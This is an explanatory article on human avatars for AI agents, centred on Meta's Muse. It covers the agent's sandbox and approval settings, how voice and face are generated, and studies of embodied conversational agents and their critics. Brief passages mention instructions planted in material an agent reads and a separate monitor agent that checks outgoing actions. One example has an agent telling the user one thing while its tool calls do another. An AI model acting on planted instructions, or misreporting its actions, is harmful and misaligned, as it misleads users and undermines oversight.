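# Human avatars as an interface to AI agents

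## How an AI agent is given a human face

A human avatar for an AI agent is an on-screen figure, with a face and usually a voice, that a person uses to give the agent tasks and learn the results. Some avatars look like filmed people, and others are cartoons with human expressions. Software makers have used animated helpers since the 1990s, but mostly to offer advice. In 2026, Meta and others began putting live, generated faces on systems that send email, spend money and operate other software, so what a user can learn from such a face became a practical question.

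This section distinguishes several things that people conflate in everyday speech. An AI agent is an AI system that not only answers but also takes actions for someone, such as sending email or making purchases. The model is the trained network that produces the agent's words and actions. The character, or persona, is the consistent personality that the model presents in conversation. The avatar is the visible figure. The operator is the person who gives the agent its tasks and must judge what it is doing. In a consumer product, the operator is the user.

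An agent's appearance, its personality and the model it runs on can be separated quite easily. Muse, Meta's personal agent, invites users to rename it and choose its appearance. In Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, the reviewer named the agent boo, turned its avatar into a cat and remarked that this made no real difference. Wallpaper*'s *Extended musings on Meta Muse* reports that the personality is kept in a text file known as the agent's "soul", which users can open and read. A user can therefore change the avatar without changing the personality.

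Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People do it unprompted, and designers can encourage it. Perez reports in *Meta says US users can now video chat with their Muse AI* that Meta expects an anthropomorphic Muse to make consumers feel more connected to their agent.

Trust is the belief that an agent will do well, and reliance is acting on what it says or does. Someone may trust an agent and still check the ticket it bought, or may doubt it and skip the check because the train leaves in ten minutes. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's reliability, so neither high trust nor caution is good in itself. If an agent gets simple bookings right 99 times in 100 and journeys with three changes right 70 times in 100, a user with calibrated trust glances at the simple bookings and reads the others line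 by line.

### From animated assistants to generated video

Microsoft sold the first widely known examples. Microsoft Bob, released in 1995, replaced the computer desktop with cartoon rooms and animal guides. Office 97 included an animated paperclip that offered advice when the program guessed that the user was doing a task such as writing a letter. Many users disliked it, and Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and later dropped it. Artists had drawn all the characters' movements in advance, and the program chose which to play. This method was crude, but it let the designers match movements to what the program was doing. The Office assistants had separate animations for searching, printing and sending mail.

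Researchers meanwhile wanted figures that could hold a conversation. They call a program an embodied conversational agent if it converses through a body, on a screen or a robot, using speech, gaze and gesture. A well-known early example is Rea, a virtual estate agent from MIT in the late 1990s. Builders of such agents connected a speech recogniser, a program that planned the reply, a speech synthesiser and an animation system that matched gestures to what the figure was about to say. *MIBURI* (2026), a paper on generating gestures for these agents, still describes existing solutions as a complex pipeline of many components. The voice assistants that reached ordinary homes in the 2010s, such as Siri and Alexa, mostly had no face.

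Another method, used in virtual reality, computes facial movements from sound. In 2015 Oculus, the headset maker that Meta owns, offered developers a tool that moved an avatar's lips to match microphone audio. Its successor, which Meta released in 2024, also moves the cheeks, eyelids and eyebrows. UploadVR's *Watch Meta's New 'Audio To Expression' Quest SDK Feature In Action* explains that the software generates plausible facial movements from audio alone, whereas a headset with face-tracking sensors can show the wearer's true expression. The tool can also animate computer-controlled characters in games, but unlike human wearers, they have no real face to compare with the estimate.

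Photorealistic faces followed. In *TalkingMachines*, Low and Wang (2025) joined a language model that works on audio to a video model with 18 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Unlike in short clips, small errors accumulate in live video because each new stretch continues from the one before, and eventually the face no longer looks like itself. Low and Wang, who work at the chatbot company Character AI, trained a fast streaming model to imitate a slower one, and report video of unlimited length without this build-up of errors. In May 2026 Avaturn released a model that generates the whole face from a single photograph, frame by frame, both while the avatar is talking and while the user is (Avaturn, 2026). Sergei Sherman, who runs the company, describes the live avatars of the previous three years as recorded video with a generated mouth pasted on top, though this comes from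 a press release for a competing design and may be unfair to the other products. By September 2026 the largest companies had entered the field. Google released Gemini 3.8 Live Avatar that month, and Meta previewed a live face for Muse.

### What Muse may do, and when it asks

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) compares the basic interface to a text thread. According to Mynavi News' *Meta「Muse」に音声対話と動くアバター 会話中もバックグラウンドで作業* (2026), a Japanese report on the live avatar, Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse within about six weeks. He said that roughly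 a quarter of them used it daily and that shopping was the most common use.

Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres with its own browser and storage. Sheasha (2026), an engineer and vice-president at Meta, explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that this machine has two isolated zones. One holds the agent, the user's files and the programs the agent runs. The other holds the security services, which the agent cannot reach. These include a separate agent, the Sentinel, which checks everything Muse sends to the outside world and asks the user's permission where necessary. Passwords stay in a store that the model cannot read. Sheasha says the design has to limit the damage because any agent of this type will make mistakes and attackers will sometimes plant instructions in the material it reads.

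The consumer announcement published the same day has a friendlier tone. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (2026) counted six terms in both texts, including "risk", "attack" and "mistake". They appeared 39 times in the engineering post and never in the announcement. The article accepts that the announcement's statements are true, and the announcement links to the engineering post. But a user who reads only the announcement has less information for judging how much trust is warranted.

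According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Muse needs the user's consent every time it makes a purchase, but for other tasks users may let it take steps without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. In The Indian Express' *‘User should always be in control’* (2026), Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, says that both purchases and sending something on a user's behalf will always require explicit approval. The UK announcement includes email among the actions that Muse displays before carrying them out, but uses the phrase "every time" only for purchases.

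Users can set when Muse asks for permission to act. According to Starry Hope's practical guide, *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026), the default is "Ask for some actions", which for connected apps covers actions that may share the user's information or make important changes. The stricter setting is "Always ask". Requests appear as cards with the options Allow and Deny. Engadget's reviewer points out that the default requires users to trust Meta's AI to distinguish low-risk actions from risky ones. Shah adds that Muse begins conservatively but may act without asking as it learns the user's preferences. If Muse doesn't ask, the action may therefore be harmless, or Muse may have inferred that the user doesn't want to be asked.

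Users have other ways to find out what Muse is doing. It keeps a record of what it has done, what it plans to do next and the permissions granted. Users can also watch the browser while the agent works in it and take over at any point. Meta also lists asking Muse directly what it is doing, but this is a different kind of check because the model generates the answer, while the browser view shows the web page the agent is working on.

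The live avatar became available to American users on 5 November. It works on phones, the web and Macs, and users can choose voice alone, the avatar beside the written conversation, or the avatar full screen. The default figure is a cartoon nicknamed Jolly, which users can swap for an animal or a more human-looking figure. Whichever figure they choose, Muse speaks, gestures and changes expression like a person.

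### One request, from microphone to face

Suppose a user taps the phone icon and says, "Book me a train ticket to Boston for Friday morning." The microphone passes on only sound. Muse reacts to the user's voice but receives no picture of the user, as Perez notes. A frown, a glance at the clock or a shrug at the word "morning" therefore doesn't reach it. Because the avatar appears in what looks like an ordinary video call, a user could easily assume that the call also transmits their expressions and gestures.

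The system then has to turn the sound into something a model can process. It can produce a written transcript, which keeps the words but loses most of the hesitation and tone. A transcript also tends to lose the recogniser's uncertainty, so if "Friday" was only slightly more probable than "Monday", the text just reads "Friday". Alternatively, the system can convert the sound into tokens from a fixed set of codes, which can preserve some of the speaker's manner. In either case, the software must detect when the user has finished. Muse Voice Transcribe, a speech recogniser that Meta offers for dictation and to outside developers, does this in the same pass as the transcription, according to 9to5Mac's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac*. DataNorth's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe* reports that the recogniser marks the end of a turn with extra tokens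 in the stream of text, and that the final transcript is ready about 0.16 seconds after the speaker stops.

Next the model produces a reply, using the request and any other information it has access to, which might include a calendar with a meeting at eleven on Friday and a stored preference for the quiet car. The reply contains words for the user ("I'll look at the morning trains") and instructions for other software. The user doesn't see the computation that produced them. If the model treated the meeting as fixed and ruled out half the timetable, the user learns this only if the model includes it in the words. The words and the instructions may also disagree. For example, a model can tell the user it is comparing prices but issue a search sorted by departure time.

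The instructions are tool calls, structured commands that a program outside the model carries out, such as opening a page or filling in a field. For the train ticket, they go to the browser on the virtual machine, and the Sentinel checks the outgoing traffic. The rail company's site registers the visit as the user's own activity, a point that Search Engine Journal found only in the engineering post. If the site requires a login, the system enters the password without showing it to the model. When the agent has found a train, Muse displays the proposed purchase and waits for approval, and the payment service Link can then issue a single-use card number. The agent may have loaded a dozen pages, met one error message and rejected several fares, but most of this detail is deliberately left out at this stage, and perhaps one sentence of it is enough for the conversation.

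An agent's task can take much longer than a normal pause in conversation. TechRadar's *I tried Meta’s new Muse AI agent* reports that Muse took a couple of minutes to return options when asked for a pair of shorts. By Meta's figures, reported in IT之家's *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子* (2026), the first sound and picture of a response arrive about 870 milliseconds after the user stops speaking. A two-minute search can't inform a reply that starts that soon, so Muse works in the background while the voice and face continue with whatever the model can offer. At 25 frames a second, a two-minute wait takes 3,000 frames of video before there is a result to report. HeyGen's *avatar inference at scale*, a technical report from a company that makes avatar video, lists agents that "keep talking until the task is done" among the things its customers want.

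According to Mynavi News's summary of Meta's technical description, a model named Muse Realtime Voice then turns the reply into speech by generating a string of speech tokens that contains both what is said and how it is said. IT之家 gives the same account. A written message can be close to neutral, but a spoken sentence always has some pitch, pace and warmth, so the system must supply a manner of speaking even when the task gives no reason to prefer one. For example, "I found a 7:40 for $59" may sound pleased or flat. The manner also depends on which of several hundred voices the user chooses. Meta's examples include the energy of a New Yorker and the flair of a pirate, neither of which is related to the task of finding a train.

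A second model, Muse Realtime Avatar, turns the same tokens into upright video of 448 by 768 pixels, computing the mouth, the expression and the movements of the body. Because the voice and face are generated from one stream, the lips close when the sound does and the eyebrows suit the tone. Older systems, such as the headset tools, lost information because they synthesised the audio first and then used another program to estimate the emotion from the finished sound. HeyGen's system follows a similar order, computing its video from a reference image, the driving audio and, optionally, some text. *MIBURI* is closer to the approach reported for Muse. Its system generates gestures directly from the internal tokens of a speech model, with separate codes for the face, the upper body and the lower body, and it works in steps of two frames to keep the delay short. The shared stream improves one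 thing, the agreement between the face and the voice, because the intended tone no longer has to be inferred from the audio.

The last component controls whose turn it is to speak. If the avatar has begun to describe the 7:40 and the user breaks in with "no, something later", the system has to detect the user's voice while its own is playing, stop the sound and the picture, and discard the rest of the sentence it had prepared. Ideally it also tracks which words the user heard, so that the model does not assume, for example, that the user heard the price. A person who falls silent when interrupted has usually also stopped what they were doing, or appears to have, but an agent of this design needs separate commands to stop speaking and to stop working. The browser may be halfway through a form for the 7:40, and it will continue unless the interruption also leads the model to issue a new instruction.

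Turn-taking also covers what the face does while the user speaks. Older avatars played a loop of idle movements. Newer ones respond throughout, and Avaturn's release gives the example of a brow that lifts at the third word because the speaker sounded surprised there. Muse's avatar also reacts during the user's turn. Meta's announcement of 5 November, which appears on WebWire as *Give Your Muse a Voice*, says this is "so you can tell it's following along", but that overstates what the reactions can show. A brow can lift at the third word because the pitch of the voice rose, before the user has said enough for the sentence to be understood. A nod shows that sound is arriving, which is useful to know on a bad connection. The user can check on the approval card whether the agent has the right day and station.

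### What the expression depends on

One can state the consequence for the face fairly exactly. Let P stand for the agent's plan and the state of its task, S for the stream of speech tokens and F for the face. In the design that Mynavi News and IT之家 report, the model's plan influences the speech, and the avatar model computes the face from the speech. If F has no other source, a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies:

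I(P; F) ≤ I(P; S)

Here I(X; Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The face cannot contain more information about the plan than the speech tokens do. While the user is talking, the face has the user's voice as a further input, but this adds information only about the user. A viewer may still notice something in the face that they missed in the voice, since a worried brow is easier to catch than a slight drop in pitch, but that information was already in the speech tokens.

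The inequality sets an upper limit, and the actual figure may be far lower. The avatar's expression can reflect the task, but only through speech. If the model learns that the morning trains are full and says so, and the voice model gives the sentence a regretful tone, the avatar will look sorry. A designer could add a direct connection, such as a browser signal that changes the avatar's posture when a page fails to load, much as the Office assistants had a movement for printing. The reports on Muse describe no such signal. In the reported design, the system computes the expression from the speech, so the expression need not reflect the agent's plan or the state of its task. The browser could be stuck on an error page for a minute while the user and the avatar discuss where to eat in Boston, and the avatar's face would still suit a conversation about restaurants.

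## The view that a human face is the best interface

Supporters of human avatars argue that people already know how to manage a conversation with their eyes, heads and hands, so an agent that does the same will be easier to work with. This argument does not depend on the avatar's face revealing the agent's plan. Justine Cassell developed the most careful version of it in the late 1990s at the MIT Media Laboratory, where her group built Rea, a virtual estate agent.

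### What a body does in a conversation

Two people talking face to face have to settle whose turn it is to speak, whether the listener is following and what to do after a misunderstanding. They do much of this without words. *Embodied Conversational Agents* (Cassell, 2001) describes a woman telling someone about a porch. She waits for the listener's reaction before going on, looks up while planning her next sentence, and repeats a hand gesture as she finishes the description.

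Cassell, Bickmore and colleagues (1999), in *Embodiment in Conversational Interfaces*, divided conversational signals by whether they contribute propositional or interactional information. Propositional information is the content of the conversation, conveyed by words or by gestures such as holding two hands apart to show a size. Interactional information regulates the exchange, as when a listener nods quickly to tell the speaker to go on. On this account, a body is useful only if it conveys one of these kinds of information. Critics such as Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had pointed out that humanlike interfaces had never succeeded and might slow users down. Cassell replied in *Embodied Conversational Interface Agents* that a figure that looks human and talks, but doesn't use its talk as people do, doesn't test whether a body helps.

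Cassell's central distinction is between a conversational function, such as giving feedback, and the behaviour that expresses it, such as a nod. A nod can also stress a word or greet someone, and a listener can also give feedback by saying "uh huh" or "I see". A nod on the words "great job" differs in meaning from a nod in the pause before them. According to Cassell and colleagues, most earlier designers had tied particular gestures to particular words. Rea's designers kept functions and behaviours separate. Input software translated sound and camera images into functions, the central modules worked only with functions, and output software chose the behaviours. To give feedback, for example, Rea could nod or say "mmhmm", whichever suited the moment.

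In the group's sample conversation, a man named Lee walks up to a large screen that shows Rea standing side-on. When he comes within range of two cameras, Rea turns towards him, says hello and asks his name. The function of the turning behaviour is to acknowledge his presence. Rea then brings up a picture of a house and starts listing its rooms. Lee looks at the figure, moves his hands and says, "Wait, tell me about the bedrooms." Under Rea's rules, a gesture alone means that the user wants the turn, and Rea would stop at the end of the sentence. Because Lee also speaks, which means he is taking the turn, Rea stops at once and then describes the bedrooms. Later, Lee answers while Rea is still talking, the system fails to catch what he said, and Rea asks him to repeat it.

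Other rules covered Lee's silences. If he paused for less than half a second, Rea treated this as a request for feedback and might nod. When he finished a statement, Rea treated his turn as over if his hands came to rest, but not if they kept moving. A system with only a microphone, such as Muse, has to wait out the silence to learn whether the user has given up the turn. Cassell's definition of an embodied conversational agent requires the program to recognise nonverbal signals as well as produce them, and Muse only produces them.

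Some designers of the time preferred characters that were plainly not human, such as a parrot built at Microsoft, because they thought a human figure raises expectations no program can meet. Cassell and colleagues answered that those expectations are useful, because users who expect a human conversation already know how to hold one. They had little evidence yet. They had not tested Rea on users, and a simple program produced its replies by mirroring the user's last remark. Test results for an earlier figure, Gandalf, which talked about the solar system, were mixed. Users relied on its turn-taking signals and preferred it to a character that displayed only emotions, but they spoke less fluently with it, and it handled misunderstandings badly.

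### Whether people treat computers as social partners

A second argument came in the 1990s from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University, who claimed that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to. This idea is known as "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA). According to Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, they reasoned that human brains evolved in a world where only living things, mostly other humans, showed rich social behaviour. A machine that gives a social cue, such as praise, therefore triggers responses that evolved for dealing with people. Reeves and Nass distinguished this from anthropomorphism, which they considered a conscious belief, because a user may know that a computer has no feelings and still be polite to it. They also held that the effect does not depend on age or experience. If they were right, a designer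 who adds a face is building on a habit that users already have.

One of their best-known experiments, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. Stanford students took a lesson from a desktop computer that showed only text. It presented 20 facts about American culture, set a 12-question test, told every student that they had got eight answers right, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the lesson with adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. The ten students who used the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from the ten who used the other one. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks about their own performance than to a third party, and the students appeared to treat the computer the same way.

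Heyselaar repeated the procedure in the Netherlands with 132 participants, mostly in their early twenties, and found no difference between the groups, which both averaged 5.7. She suggests that people respond this way to new technology, and do so less as they get used to it. Another explanation she mentions is that people now assume all computers share their data, so participants may have been polite in both rooms. This would explain why both scores are close to the original polite group's 5.6, but the comparison is loose because the studies were done three decades apart in different countries.

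A follow-up, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found an effect in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, but none in adults aged 18 to 29. Students who were about 20 in the early 1990s are now in their early fifties, only slightly older than the 43 to 51 group. This pattern contradicts the claim that everybody responds in the same way, and it fits the idea that people keep the habits they formed when a technology was new to them.

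Results with newer machines are uneven. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) adapted the politeness research that Nass, Moon and Carney published in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999) to a robot, but their data did not support the prediction that people would be polite to it. *One size fits all?* (January 2026) reports that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adjusted the task to suit robots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* found that humanlike wording in chatbots still made users feel more as if someone were present, though most effects were smaller than in the study it repeated. Some researchers predict that people will respond socially to language models because the models are still new (*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*). Designers can expect some users to respond socially, though probably less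 as talking agents become ordinary.

### What people will tell a virtual interviewer

A University of Southern California study gives more specific support for avatars. It examined whether people would be more open with a virtual interviewer than with a human one, for instance about their mental health. Patients often hold back because they fear being judged. A computer questionnaire removes that fear, but it also removes any sense of a sympathetic listener, which a virtual human might provide without bringing back the fear.

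*It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper on the study by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, describes an on-screen woman who asked about topics such as sleep, nodded, and said she was sorry to hear bad news. The experimenters told some participants that the figure was an AI system. They told the others that it was like a puppet, and that a colleague in the next room could see and hear them and would choose its replies. Regardless of what participants were told, a person controlled the figure in some sessions and software controlled it in the rest, so the design separated participants' beliefs about what controlled the figure from what actually did.

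The team recruited 239 people through Craigslist and analysed data from 154, with 77 in each belief group. Those who believed they were talking to a computer scored lower on fear of negative evaluation (16.5 against 18.6) and on trying to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8) than those who believed a person was in control. Who was actually in control had no significant effect on either measure, although participants found the human-controlled version easier to use, probably because the software made more mistakes. One participant who had heard about the colleague next door said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

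The effects are modest. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. The researchers also dropped everyone who misidentified who was in control, so the result applies to people who accepted what the experimenter told them. The conference paper measured how people felt about disclosing rather than what they disclosed. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, the journal version found that people who believed they were talking only to a computer disclosed more openly and honestly.

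Everyone in this experiment saw the same face, so the difference came from the belief that no person was watching. The finding therefore favours an avatar that users know is automated, since a company that passed its avatar off as human would lose that advantage. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found something similar in mock job interviews. Participants formed the same impression of the interviewer whether or not they thought it was human, but they made more effort to please it when they thought it was.

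*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) found that 24 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on an anonymous checklist. A larger second sample showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant. In the first study, the soldiers always completed the checklist before the interview, and the interviewer worded the questions slightly differently and asked them after several minutes of friendly talk. Any of these could have produced the extra reports, so the study does not establish whether the face itself helped.

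Zhu and Broadbent, at the University of Auckland, found a less favourable result. *Computer's human-likeness and its effects on willingness to disclose health-relevant information* (2022), their trial's entry in the ANZCTR registry, describes randomly assigning adults aged 18 to 35 to an animated digital human, a typed chatbot or an online questionnaire. According to MedPath's summary of the trial, participants answering questions about loneliness presented themselves most favourably to the digital human, less so to the chatbot and least so in the questionnaire. A humanlike figure may bring back some of the wish to look good, even when users know that nobody is there, a possibility that Gratch and colleagues had themselves raised.

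There is also some evidence for presenting an agent as human. *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that people opened up more to a chatbot with a human name and a human introduction. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* adds that the effects were small and that participants trusted neither version significantly more. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) studied text conversations with 492 participants and found that AI-written replies created more closeness than human ones during personal talk, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. None of these chatbots had a face. A false human label can also increase closeness, the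 benefit in Kleinert's experiments, while reducing freedom from judgement, the benefit in the interview study. Someone who has to tell an agent about an unpaid bill or a form they can't understand probably has more use for freedom from judgement than for closeness.

### A photorealistic interviewer and a chatbot

The faces in these older studies were computer-drawn. Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2026), in *Talking Surveys*, tested a generated face that looks like a filmed person. Eighty people in the United Kingdom completed a questionnaire about either their personality or their everyday mental slips, such as forgetting why they had walked into a room. An AI interviewer asked follow-up questions after some of the answers. Half the participants typed to a chatbot. The other half chose one of six photorealistic avatars and talked to it, much as they would on a video call. The same language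 model wrote the questions for both groups, and all participants were told in the introduction that they would be dealing with an AI assistant.

| Average result | Avatar | Chatbot | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 29.3 | 14.3 | yes |
| Informativeness per answer | 285 | 142 | yes |
| Seconds spent answering | 15.3 | 22.0 | yes |
| Relevance (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.99 | yes |
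| Clarity (0 to 2) | 1.84 | 1.98 | yes |
| Specificity (0 to 2) | 1.32 | 1.17 | no |
| Personal disclosures per answer | 1.68 | 1.32 | no |
| Naturalness of the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.90 | no |
| Experience with the agent (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.40 | no |

People who talked to the avatar took less time than people who typed and gave answers twice as long, but their answers were slightly less clear and relevant. They did not enjoy it more. Of the 40 who had used the avatar, 18 said they would rather type, 13 preferred to keep talking and nine had no preference. Of the 40 who had typed, 35 wanted to go on typing, but they knew the avatar only from a description. Spoken answers were significantly longer and more informative, in the statistical sense, only for the personality questionnaire. The questions about mental slips were narrower and perhaps more embarrassing, so this could be a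 milder form of what the Auckland trial found.

Many participants praised the avatar, and several felt that it had listened to them. Others complained that it paused for too long, interrupted them, and nodded and moved its head in a loop. Users of both versions disliked generic replies, which one described as their own words repeated with the tenses changed. A few found the avatar creepy. Krajcovic and colleagues connect this with the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that almost-human figures cause unease. One participant said the conversation felt fairly natural as long as they didn't look at the screen.

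Some of these complaints concern technology that companies have improved since the researchers chose their avatar service in late 2024. The study cites a finding that people in conversation start replying within 0.62 seconds in three-quarters of turns and within 1.69 seconds in 95 per cent. Meta's figure for Muse is between the two, at about 0.87 seconds, so Muse would seem a little slow but not strange. Faster video won't help the participant who was uneasy because no person was there. Krajcovic and Kuric also have a commercial interest, since they are affiliated with the research arm of UXtweak, a user-research company that supplied the participants from its panel and helped pay for the study.

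### Whether a voice alone would do as well

Because the avatar group spoke and the chatbot group typed, *Talking Surveys* changed the face and the voice together. Its numbers suggest that speech accounts for most of the gain. From the averages, participants spoke at about 115 words a minute and typed at about 39. The measure of informativeness adds up the surprisal of every word in an answer, so that a rare word counts for more than a common one:

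informativeness = Σ log(1 / p(w))

Here p(w) is the frequency of the word w in English. The score is a sum over words, so an answer with twice as many equally rare words scores twice as high. Dividing the average score by the average word count gives about 9.7 per word for the avatar and 9.9 for the chatbot. Answers to the avatar scored higher because they were longer, and people generally use more words when they speak than when they type. A third group, talking to the same voice without a picture, would have shown whether the face added anything.

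Cassell's own distinction strengthens this objection, because if "uh huh" performs the same function as a nod, a voice can often replace a face. A body adds a second channel that works at the same time as speech, so an agent can nod without talking over the user. Rea could use its hands to show how far a garden extended while saying that the garden was nice, and Cassell and colleagues expected visible signals to help in noisy places. These advantages matter more for showing someone round a house than for buying a train ticket, where the screen can display the timetable.

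Direct comparisons of body and voice are only partly relevant to avatars. In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of conversations with either a humanoid robot or a plain loudspeaker, each with four voices that varied in how human they sounded. Both the body and the voice affected how humanlike the agent seemed, and the voice may have mattered more. Neither had a significant effect on trust. Participants only watched the conversations, so the study could not test whether a body makes turn-taking easier.

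A voice can suggest a body. Cheng, Bloch and colleagues (2026), in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, had 24 people talk with agents they could only hear. In some conversations the voice came from a particular place in the room, and in some the agent made the sounds of everyday activity, such as typing on a laptop. Both additions made the agent seem more present, but the sounds of activity also made it seem less attentive and its messages harder to follow. An agent that seems present but distracted fails Cassell's purpose, because the body is supposed to show that the agent is listening.

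Cheng and colleagues note that earlier studies generally found that users had a worse experience when an agent had no visible form. They also cite research in which voice-only agents worked better for drivers. A driver would miss most of an avatar's nods or look away from the road to see them.

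## The view that machines should not look like people

Ben Shneiderman rejected Cassell's assumption that conversation between people is a good model for using a computer. In 1982 he had coined the term "direct manipulation" for programs in which people point at objects on the screen and see the effect at once. In 1997 he debated the merits of direct manipulation and software agents with Pattie Maes, who led a group building such agents at the MIT Media Laboratory. His main concern was that users stay in control. Later critics raised other objections, and a design can answer one without answering the rest. They argued that a humanlike machine obscures who is responsible for it, weakens trust between people, or leads users to credit it with qualities it lacks.

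### Seeing the work or addressing a character

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), the published record of the debate, Shneiderman began with a program for choosing films that showed 1,500 of them as dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong type, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. When fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared. Each step was small and reversible, so users could predict what the program would do. Shneiderman thought this would lead them to take responsibility for the result.

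Another of Shneiderman's displays plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days they had waited for a treatment plan. His team first took some odd lines of dots for a bug. Clicking on the dots showed a group from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern of this kind, whereas people see them almost immediately.

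He argued that a humanlike figure deceives users, makes software harder to predict, reduces their control and takes away their sense of having done the job themselves. Pointing to failures such as Microsoft Bob, he predicted that neither speech nor social interfaces would become a general way of using computers. The wide use of Siri, Alexa and chatbots has since proved that forecast wrong, but an interface can be widely used and still give people too little control.

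Maes replied that computers had become too complex, and their users too busy, for people to do everything themselves. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she still wouldn't fix it. Someone who hires a mechanic gives up control of the details but still decides what needs doing. Her group had built Kasbah, a marketplace where a user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and sell it within two months. The agent then haggled within those limits, much as Muse now negotiates for its users.

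Maes was defending delegation to software agents, and she did not argue for giving them faces. She said that agents need not look or talk like people and that the most successful ones were almost invisible. Shneiderman read out an older passage in which she predicted agents that would appear as living entities and show their state through facial expressions. She answered that the passage described separate research on synthetic characters. She agreed with him that users must understand what an agent does and be able to take over. The best-known early argument for software agents therefore gives little support to human avatars.

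Maes also limited her case to tasks where mistakes, such as suggesting the wrong web page, do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Mistakes do more harm when an agent spends money and sends email, so the supervision that Shneiderman wanted matters more. Supervision is still difficult. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed people using commercial agents for the kinds of tasks that companies advertise, and found usability problems that limited both delegation and oversight.

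*Software as Content* (2026) extends Shneiderman's argument to chatbots. A chat box, like the command lines of early computers, doesn't show what the user can do. The paper proposes that an agent answer in words when a sentence is enough, and build a small application when the user needs to see and change things. For the train to Boston, this might be a timetable that the user can sort by price, whereas an avatar that reads out six fares makes the user remember them.

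The control argument is therefore much stronger against a face that replaces the display of the agent's work than against one that appears beside it. Muse's browser view and approval cards don't depend on the avatar, but users can make the avatar fill the screen, which on a phone leaves little room for a timetable.

### Who answers for the machine

Shneiderman complained that newspapers often blamed the computer when something went wrong. In his view the cause was always a programmer or an operator. A British group reached a similar position in September 2010, at a robotics meeting held by two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that nobody had asked the group for a document.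 The academics wanted something to show for their time, so they wrote the Principles of Robotics.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist, reproduces the five principles in *The Ethical Roboticist*. According to these principles, robots are tools and products, and humans are the responsible agents. Designers should not exploit vulnerable users by making robots deceptive, and "their machine nature should be transparent". It should also be possible to establish who is legally responsible for a robot.

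The group wrote about robots, but the reasoning also applies to an agent on a screen, and it does not rule out a human face. An avatar that a company clearly presents as software need not deceive anyone, but one that looked hurt when a lonely customer tried to cancel a subscription would come close to what the principles forbid. *Robot transparency, trust and utility* argues that an agent can be emotionally engaging while its machine nature stays transparent. The paper presents this as a claim for a research programme to support, and warns that non-specialists find it hard to work out how a robot reasons just by watching it. On this view, an "AI" label is only part of transparency, because a user may know that the agent is a machine without knowing why it made a particular choice.

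Establishing who is responsible is harder. Suppose Muse buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday. The user approved the purchase, Meta built the system that proposed it, and the rail company's site recorded an ordinary visit by the customer. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that if robots are not responsible, using them replaces agents who are, and that responsibility is often spread through nested systems that people only partly understand. A human travel agent who booked the wrong day could explain the mistake and might lose the customer. An avatar can look sorry, but the user still doesn't know who will pay for another ticket.

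Maes thought that people should be responsible for their own agents, because the software runs on their behalf. This view fits Kasbah, where the user set the price limits, but it fits Muse less well, because by default Meta's system decides which actions need approval.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026), the investor Roger McNamee accuses AI companies of trying to evade accountability when they describe their products as "going rogue" or scheming. Such words may also be the shortest accurate description of what a system did, and a company can use them and still accept the blame. A human face may similarly draw attention away from the agent's maker, but the maker can put its name and a way to complain next to the face.

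### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was concerned more with the public than with a product's users. *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, his May 2023 essay for The Atlantic, begins with the counterfeiting of money, which societies have long treated as a serious crime. Forged notes harm even people who never accept one, because everyone then has reason to doubt the notes they receive. Dennett thought that AI systems able to pass for people would damage trust in the same way. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted to outlaw making them and passing them on.

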